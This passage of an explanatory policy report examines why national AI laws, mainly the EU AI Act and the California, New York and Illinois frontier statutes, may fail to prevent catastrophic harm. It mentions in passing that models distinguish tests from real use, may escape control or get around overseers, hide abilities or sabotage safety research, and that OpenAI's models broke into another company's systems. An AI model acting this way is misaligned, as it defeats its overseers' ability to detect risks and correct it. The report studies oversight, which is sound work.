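# Why national AI laws alone may fail to prevent catastrophic harm

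## What national AI laws can and cannot reach

National AI laws are the rules that a country, a state within it or a bloc such as the European Union sets for people who build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Many deal with familiar wrongs such as discrimination or fraud. A smaller, newer group aims at catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss, up to irreversible harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, discusses several ways advanced AI could contribute to serious harm, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control.

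AI systems cross borders more easily than law enforcement does. A company can design a model in one country, train it in a second and sell it in a third, and the model can injure people in a fourth. As Bengio and colleagues point out, this makes it harder for any one government to deal with harm from abroad. It also leaves room for regulatory arbitrage, which means changing where or how an activity happens to avoid a stricter law. Governments also differ widely in their capacity to supervise AI, and incompatible national standards can make safety measures less effective. National law may still be useful, but the size of the gap it leaves depends on which parts of a developer's work it covers and what officials can do to a developer who ignores it.

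### From chips to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A statute that applied to "the most capable models" would leave developers unsure whether it covered them, so each law sets its own threshold, usually based on the amount of computation ("compute") used in training. Compute is an imperfect stand-in for danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, compares such stand-ins to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which is much easier to enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some slow driving is dangerous and some fast driving is safe.

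A law can fail to cover new versions of the technology it regulates. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added royalties to the price of devices for making digital copies of music. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out recordings on computer hard drives. When an early MP3 player came on sale, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover it, and acknowledged that the ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Compute thresholds could become outdated in the same way. Developers now improve models partly by letting them use more compute when answering, and a threshold that counts only training compute misses this, as Bengio and colleagues note.

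Law can act at several points in a model's life, starting with the supply of specialised chips. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes how the United States has tried since October 2022 to block China's access to high-end chips and the equipment for making them, with the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, which control key parts of the supply chain. The next point is training. A large training run needs many chips working together, so a government can require the developer to give notice, hold a licence or carry out tests.

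After training a model, a company may use it itself before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This internal deployment is hard to supervise from outside because there is no product on sale and no customer to complain. A law that applies only when a company puts a model on the market may not cover internal use.

Regulators have the most tools at the release stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists seven measures that a national regulator could already require of companies that run models for customers, including identity checks, output filters, limits on the rate of requests and an off-switch. These measures all bind a cooperative company inside the country, but not a foreign provider that sells nothing there or a state that runs a model on its own machines. Open-weight models widen this gap because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without going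 through the developer.

### Making rules, judging conduct and compelling obedience

International lawyers divide a country's jurisdiction into the power to make rules about conduct, the power to judge whether someone has broken them, and the power to force that person to comply. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, Ryngaert (2021) explains that the distinction matters because different limits apply to each power. His subject is the Restatement (Fourth), a summary of US foreign relations law that the American Law Institute published in 2018.

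*The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), a ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice, is still a standard authority on how far a state's laws reach. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did on a French ship. The court sided with Turkey, holding that international law leaves states wide freedom to apply their laws, and the jurisdiction of their courts, to acts abroad. It was much stricter about enforcing those laws abroad. Unless custom or a treaty allows it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

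Turkey could punish Demons because his ship came into a Turkish port. The Turkish penal code covered certain offences committed abroad by foreigners against Turks, but only if the authorities arrested the offender in Turkey. Had the *Lotus* sailed straight home to France, Turkey could not have punished him under that law.

Extraterritorial laws, which claim to bind people or acts outside the country that made them, are therefore ordinary. The Restatement, as excerpted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, recognises a state's power to make law for conduct abroad that has a "substantial effect within its territory". Ryngaert gives an example from 1993, when the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurance companies because their dealings had hurt American insurers, although British rules already covered those companies. An AI law can claim to bind a foreign developer on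 similar grounds. However, US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

A court can hear a case about harm abroad if the defendant lives or has its seat in the court's own country, and it may apply foreign law in doing so. Dutch judges, for example, heard claims against Shell over oil spills in Nigeria and considered the company's liability under Nigerian law. The victims of an AI disaster might therefore be able to sue in the developer's home country even if their own courts have no power over the developer. Lawyers disagree about whether international law limits courts' power to hear such cases at all. The Restatement says that it generally does not, apart from the immunity that protects foreign states, while Ryngaert thinks that it at least potentially does.

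A developer's location matters most when officials try to enforce the law. Officials can seize property, arrest people and close offices in their own country, but elsewhere they need the local government's help. They have leverage over a developer with staff, bank accounts or many paying customers in their country, but a developer with none of these can often ignore them.

### How a law can fail

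A national law against catastrophic AI harm can fail because the activity is outside the law's reach or moves outside it. It can also fail because a violation goes undetected or unpunished, or because no penalty could match the harm.

The AI industry most often warns that companies will move out of a law's reach. OpenAI has argued that regulatory arbitrage will push development towards countries with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this and calls the idea that China is an AI "wild west" largely a myth. A company that dislikes a rule may also comply with it, or its government may extend the rule to follow it abroad, as *AI regulation* sets out. Dangerous work can often escape a national law without anyone relocating. It may have been abroad from the start, or it may fall outside a statutory definition while the developer stays where it is.

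Regulators need information to detect a breach, and full information about how AI companies manage risk is not public. Even an inspector with access to a model may miss problems, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

The economics of deterrence ties detection and punishment together. Gary Becker gave it its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an essay that starts from the observation that societies do not take obedience to law for granted and spend money to secure it. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a breach only if

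chance of punishment × size of the penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer can save $40 million by skipping a legally required safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $100 million. If the regulator discovers only half of such breaches and collects only half of the fines it imposes, the chance of punishment is one in four. The expected fine is then $25 million, which is less than the developer saves by skipping the test. The government can fix this by raising the fine above $160 million or the chance of punishment above 40 per cent. But if the developer keeps all its assets abroad, the chance of collecting a fine may be close to zero, and then no fine would be large enough to deter it.

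The condition is simplified because it assumes that a company cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. Executives also fear prison and disgrace. A regulator may also be able to impose a market-access sanction, an order that keeps a product off a market. Unlike a fine, this does not require collecting money from a company abroad, and its effect depends on how much the developer earns in that market. But the gain from a breach can be much larger than the cost of a test. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

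Better detection does not solve the separate problem of penalties that are too small for the harm. To make a company bear the full expected cost of its actions, a fine would have to equal the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If that chance is one in four, the fine would have to be four times the harm. No company could pay that for a pandemic or the collapse of a payments system. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages or fine that a court could order. Once the penalty exceeds what the company can pay, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra.

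### Rules before harm and penalties after it

Ex ante rules, such as speed limits, licences, tests and inspections, impose duties that apply before harm occurs. Ex post penalties follow a breach or a harm. For example, a driver who hits a child faces damages and perhaps prison. The two often work together. A driver who speeds past a school can be fined even if nobody is hurt, and that fine is an ex post penalty for breaking an ex ante rule.

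Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. The party at fault may be unable to pay for catastrophic AI harm, which is a strong reason not to rely on liability alone. The chance of escaping a lawsuit is probably another, because victims would have to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and the blame may lie with the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, or the user. Knowledge of the risk favors liability, because a developer usually understands its own model better than any official does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation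 alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better.

Penalties imposed after the fact are even less effective when the harm cannot be undone. After a factory fire, damages pay for a new factory and other owners install sprinklers, but money cannot bring back people killed in an engineered pandemic, and other developers may have no later chance to apply the lesson. The penalty can then only help by deterring companies beforehand. It will do little to deter a company that thinks the disaster very unlikely, or that would go bankrupt at a small fraction of the damages.

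The deterrence condition gives ex ante rules an advantage. A fine for skipping a test has to outweigh only what the developer gains by skipping it, not the harm from a catastrophe that the test might have prevented, so the company may be able to pay it. But the government has to decide in advance which test to require, and it may not know. Major legislation usually takes years to draft and put into effect, while, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the best AI systems improve from month to month.

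### Could a few national laws be enough?

The border problem is arguably smaller than it looks, because very few companies can build a frontier model and most of them are in two countries. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers in the United States produced 64.5 per cent of the world's notable AI models in 2024, and developers in China 24.2 per cent. "Notable" loosely covers any model with more than 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million, so the concentration was probably greater at the frontier. If the two governments supervised their own developers well, they would cover most of the danger without a treaty. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that unanimity is unrealistic, but that aligning basic rules across the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction would go a long way towards deterring regulatory arbitrage.

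National laws can also have effects well beyond the country that passes them. CeSIA concludes that countries cannot regulate AI effectively on their own, but it also describes the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU standards everywhere because that is cheaper than building a separate product for Europe, and other governments copy the EU's rules. American chip controls, with the help of two allies, affect work in China at sites that American inspectors could not enter.

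This argument is much stronger for the United States and China than for other countries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) finds that very strict British rules might deprive British citizens of the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much. It also finds that doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to protect its citizens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that a British law must have international scope because frontier developers work all over the world and models easily cross borders.

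Even the two countries that could act have a reason to wait for each other. Safety measures may slow a country's own developers, and that slowdown looks worse to a government that believes its rivals are doing nothing. Few developers are capable now, but their number may grow. Better open models, and methods for training a model across many scattered computers that are now in early experiments, could let more people build models close to the most advanced ones.

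According to Bengio and colleagues, the costs of international coordination include lost national sovereignty, long negotiations between governments with different goals, and less room for countries to experiment with rules and learn from one another's mistakes. That last cost is easy to underrate when nobody yet knows which rules work. Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, therefore consider each policy area separately. They see strong benefits from international rules on the oversight of companies that rent out computing power, on model evaluations and on incident monitoring, but weaker or mixed benefits for data privacy and the distribution of chips. On that view, national laws can cover much of AI policy, provided that governments can tell which areas need international rules.

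### What real cases can test

No AI catastrophe has yet tested any of these laws, so the evidence has to come from cases that each show one part of the problem. The texts of the laws in force in the European Union and in American states show which developers and which stages of a model's life legislators have tried to cover. An intrusion by one company's AI into another company's systems can show whether the authorities find out in time and whether they have any rule to apply. Offshore computing can show whether activity moves out of a law's reach, and fines left unpaid by foreign companies show how much more easily a regulator can rule against a company than collect from it. Industrial disasters such as Bhopal and Fukushima did not involve AI, but they provide real figures for the gap between what a catastrophe costs and what the company responsible can pay. The nuclear, chemical and biological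 weapons treaties show whether governments can close these gaps by binding themselves to common rules, and how much depends on verification, which means using inspections, measurements or records to check that each party is complying.

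## The European Union's AI Act and foreign developers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, is the strongest attempt so far to bind AI developers based in other countries. Europe has few frontier developers of its own. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* notes that the Act will mostly police non-European companies, since France's Mistral competes with the American and Chinese leaders but does not match them. The EU therefore relies on the size of its market to make foreign companies comply.

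Much of the Act has little to do with catastrophic harm. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights, and sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as education. Those rules apply to AI systems, which are finished applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build such systems, and places extra duties on providers of the most advanced models. The Act defines a provider as a company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name.

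### How the Act covers a company abroad

Article 2 of the Act (reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA) covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A Californian company that sells access to its model in France therefore has the same duties as a French one.

For AI systems, the Act also covers foreign companies that provide or use a system if its output is used in the EU, even if nobody sold the system there. Legislators gave the reason in recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. A European firm could hire a contractor abroad to run a high-risk system on European data and send back the results. Without the output rule, the firm would benefit from a system that European law did not cover.

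The output rule does not extend to general-purpose models as such. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act covers them only if they are on the EU market. A foreign laboratory that keeps its model out of the EU and sends no output there has no obligations under the Act.

Foreign providers must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. This gives the Commission a local contact, but the representative need not hold any money to cover a fine. A foreign company has already left fines from European privacy regulators unpaid.

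### Which models count, and what their providers must do

The Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models is "systemic risk". The definition, which appears alongside artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from a model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the model. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition is much broader than catastrophic harm and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of loss. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, and cyberattacks, but also harmful manipulation.

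A model can enter this group by crossing a compute threshold, which a compliance summary, *EU AI Act*, gives as 10^25 floating-point operations, or elementary arithmetic steps. A machine doing a billion billion of them every second would need about 116 days to reach it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission can also designate a model for the group on its own initiative. This lets it deal with a dangerous model that a developer trained with less compute.

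Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it fail, and must assess and reduce the risks. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models.

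These rules apply before any harm occurs, but they do not require a provider to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### What the Commission can order

Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to do so through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules, and many governments were slow to set up these authorities. Marcelin found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only 8 of the 27 member states. The rules for AI models avoid that problem because the Commission alone enforces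 them.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 outside experts. The Commission may request access to the model through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach it, or through other means, including the source code.

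Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider meet its obligations, or that it reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the provider restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) likens this to EU competition cases, in which companies offer remedies to settle an investigation before they are found in breach.

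Under Article 101, a company that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text sets the same ceiling for refusing information or access as for breaking the Act's other rules on models, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for such refusals. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show intent or negligence, send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

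### Eleven days of revenue

For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the 3 per cent ceiling on fines is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of turnover. The €15 million alternative sets the ceiling only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, such as a young developer with a powerful model and few sales.

With a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine is $375 million. If a month's delay for the required safety tests cost a tenth of that month's revenue, or about $417 million, the company would gain by releasing a new model without them.

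Withdrawal from the market can cost much more than the fine. If the same company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, exclusion would cost it $10 billion a year, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after about 55 days.

But an order to withdraw a leading model would also hurt Europeans. Businesses that had built services on it would have to replace it, and Europe has no equally capable model of its own. A developer might reasonably doubt that the Commission would issue such an order. The threat is also weak against a company that earns little in Europe. If Europe provides 3 per cent of a company's revenue, a year's exclusion would cost it no more than the maximum fine.

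Neither sanction stops a company from training a model in another country or using it there internally. Under the *Lotus* rule, European officials cannot shut a data centre in Texas, but they can make access to the European market depend on how a company behaves at home. The duty to reduce risks from development gives them some basis for this, although legal experts dispute whether the Act covers unreleased models. If a company gives up the European market, officials lose that leverage, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease that began with its model could still reach Europe.

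The Commission could tell a provider to stop offering an open-weight model in Europe, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. One such model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026. The Next Web describes it as a 2.8-trillion-parameter system billed as the world's largest open-weight model.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, though reports of when enforcement began range from that date to 1 September. Mätzler, whose work as a lawyer for model providers put him close to the process, gives the 24 August date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner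 responsible for technology, said that the Commission had first used its powers that week. The September date comes from later coverage, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv reported that these companies were asked about copyright, while only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security, so the safety effort was smaller than the total suggests. The Commission asked those developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen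 did not name the developers, and said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers when those fall short. In the autumn it also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their models. By late November the known enforcement steps against model providers were still requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that urged the Commission to follow these requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines.

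Four months without a fine is weak evidence about the Commission's resolve. It moved at a similar pace under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, then against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the proceedings still made platforms take compliance more seriously.

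Staffing is a better reason for doubt. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web, and monitors several of the world's richest companies. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a figure of 40 for everyone in the office who works on AI safety. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel adds expertise, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may be the best source on what happens inside a company before release.

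In the months before August 2026, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and had to rely on the companies' goodwill. Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the new powers took effect. A company that refuses access now risks a fine, but the Commission still needs people who can find dangerous capabilities in the models.

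### Obeying the letter of the law

A company can also reduce its duties without breaking the Act. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Such conduct complies with the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They cite estimates that compliance could add up to 17 per cent to the development costs of affected projects, so the savings may be large.

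Some of these strategies are meant to put a product outside the Act. The definition of an AI system requires some autonomy, so a company could add a person who formally makes each decision, although people tend to follow the machine's advice. It could also place that person outside Europe, so that only the person's decision, and not the AI's output, enters the EU. Recital 22 is meant to cover such arrangements, but Yew and colleagues think that having a human in the middle makes it arguable whether Europeans are using an AI's output. They compare companies that do this to seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to produce similar plants that did not legally count as modified.

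Developers could also use the Act's exemptions to avoid its rules. The Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it does not clearly exclude commercial research from this exemption. A company could label work aimed at the market as research, much as Japan for years killed about 330 whales annually under a scientific exemption from whaling rules. The Act also has exemptions for open-source software. Yew and colleagues warn of "open-washing", in which a company claims the exemption while withholding documentation or attaching a restrictive licence.

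The remaining strategies keep a product under the Act but move it into a less demanding category. For example, a company selling AI to schools could avoid the heavier duties for high-risk educational systems by presenting its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education.

Most of this concerns ordinary AI products more than catastrophic harm. The open-source exemption for models, for instance, does not apply to those with systemic risk. Frontier developers are probably more tempted to stay below the compute threshold, keep a powerful model in-house, or leave the European market. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoision of the Act so far, and many of their examples come from other fields. The tactic failed in one of these examples, in which people sued Google under an Illinois law on biometric data. Google argued that the law did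 not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

### American opposition and the partial delay

Because most of the leading developers are American, enforcement also depends on relations with Washington. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Uuk cites a November 2026 *Financial Times* report that Brussels had not yet persuaded President Trump to support a global agreement on AI, but hoped for more success after the Democrats won the midterm elections. An order to withdraw a leading American model could easily turn into a dispute between governments, which gives the Commission another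 reason to hesitate, although it did send the August requests despite American opposition.

The EU has meanwhile delayed part of the Act itself. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted in 2026. Wilson Sonsini sets out what changed:

| Duties | When they apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as education | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
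| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Not postponed; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The delay therefore weakens protection against discrimination and faulty products more than protection against catastrophe. The amendments may still affect the frontier rules indirectly, because they also make the AI Office responsible for AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Before the amendments passed, Christoph warned that these duties would make the office's staffing problem worse.

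### The companies that signed

Despite these weaknesses, foreign companies have cooperated with the EU. The AI Office worked with providers and others on a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and describes one way to meet the Act's duties. According to Christoph, the signatories as of May 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was the most prominent company not to sign. The Commission says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it.

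A company that does not sign the code of practice must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. According to the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories should expect more requests for information and provide more detail. Signing can also help a company later, because the Commission considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

Signatories must submit a safety and security framework and reports on their models to the AI Office. American companies are thus explaining their safety practices to a European regulator, even though no treaty obliges them to. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered material about their incidents, but that the AI Office found it insufficient and sent formal requests. Neither company is publicly known to have refused to answer.

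This is good evidence that access to a large market can make foreign developers report to a regulator, but weaker evidence that they have become safer, because the Commission still gets much of its information from the companies themselves. The open letter to EU leaders says that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results.

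## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Most leading AI developers are American, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI harm, though three states had. California's law already applies, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### How regulation fell to the states

In 2023 the federal government seemed likely to regulate AI before the states did. OpenAI was calling for licences for powerful models, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. President Trump's second administration then turned federal policy towards deregulation and the race with China, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS. State legislators continued to work on AI laws.

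California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter than its current law. According to Lawfare, the bill would have required outside audits and a shutdown mechanism, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he agreed that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, but wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report stressed transparency. Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires disclosure but omits the audits, shutdown mechanism and liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators in other states also shifted from liability towards transparency.

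New York also softened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before finalizing it. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would follow. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

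### Whom the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning but not the compute used to answer questions. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely tracks both.

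The revenue threshold exempts small companies, but also any well-funded developer that sells nothing. Suppose investors give a company $10 billion to train a powerful model that it uses only internally. The company does not need to publish a safety framework, because it has little revenue, or a report on the model, because it never releases it. It still has to report serious incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York name only large frontier developers.

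California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year from 2027. It can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to close such a gap.

New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it could cover a large Chinese developer with customers there. But if that company had no assets in the United States, New York would have as much trouble collecting a penalty as a European regulator would, and a state has no foreign ministry or export controls to use instead.

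### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

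The definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so one cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property meets it, but two unrelated attacks that destroy $600 million each do not. Losses in share value do not count. The definition is much narrower than the EU's "systemic risk", which can include harm to fundamental rights.

These numbers tell a developer which risks to plan for. Its duties do not wait until 50 people are dead.

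### What developers must publish and report

In California, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

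SB 53 also covers internal deployment, whereas the EU's rules only arguably do. The developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses. In New York, the state must agree to the schedule.

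Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most incidents count only if someone is hurt or killed. This gap mattered when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

New York also requires large developers to register. They must file a statement of their owners, offices and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and charge developers for its costs. Registration is well short of a licence, because the office does not judge whether the model is safe. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year earns that in less than a second. However, the office can write further rules and could use that power to ask for more information.

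The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the Illinois details in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the reporting deadline comes from *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026), which describes the bill as legislators passed it.

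| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Closely tracks California and New York |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
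| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for registration failures | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What a violation could cost

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company up to 1,500 times as much. If the developer could gain $417 million by skipping a month of safety tests, as in the earlier European example, California would have to prove at least 417 violations to cancel out that gain, even if it caught every breach.

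California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million "per violation" but does not define what counts as a single violation. How courts count violations may therefore matter more than the cap. If a company released a model without a safeguard it had promised in its framework, a court might find one violation. It might find a second if the company's report on the model contained a misleading statement. If it treated each day on the market as a new violation, the maximum would reach $365 million after a year. The penalty must reflect the severity of the violation, so a court could impose much less.

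A court order suspending a model could cost more than any of these sums. SB 53's penalty clause contains no provision for withdrawing a model, but the Act leaves remedies under other laws intact. One of those laws, California's Unfair Competition Law, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. If a judge suspended a model that brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, the company would lose $1 million in under two hours. No court has yet ruled on whether SB 53 can support such an order.

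Reputational damage is harder to estimate. If a court finds that a developer broke its own safety promises, banks and hospitals may hesitate to buy from it, and lawyers for people harmed by a model could cite the finding. But these consequences follow only if someone proves the breach.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project,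 a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

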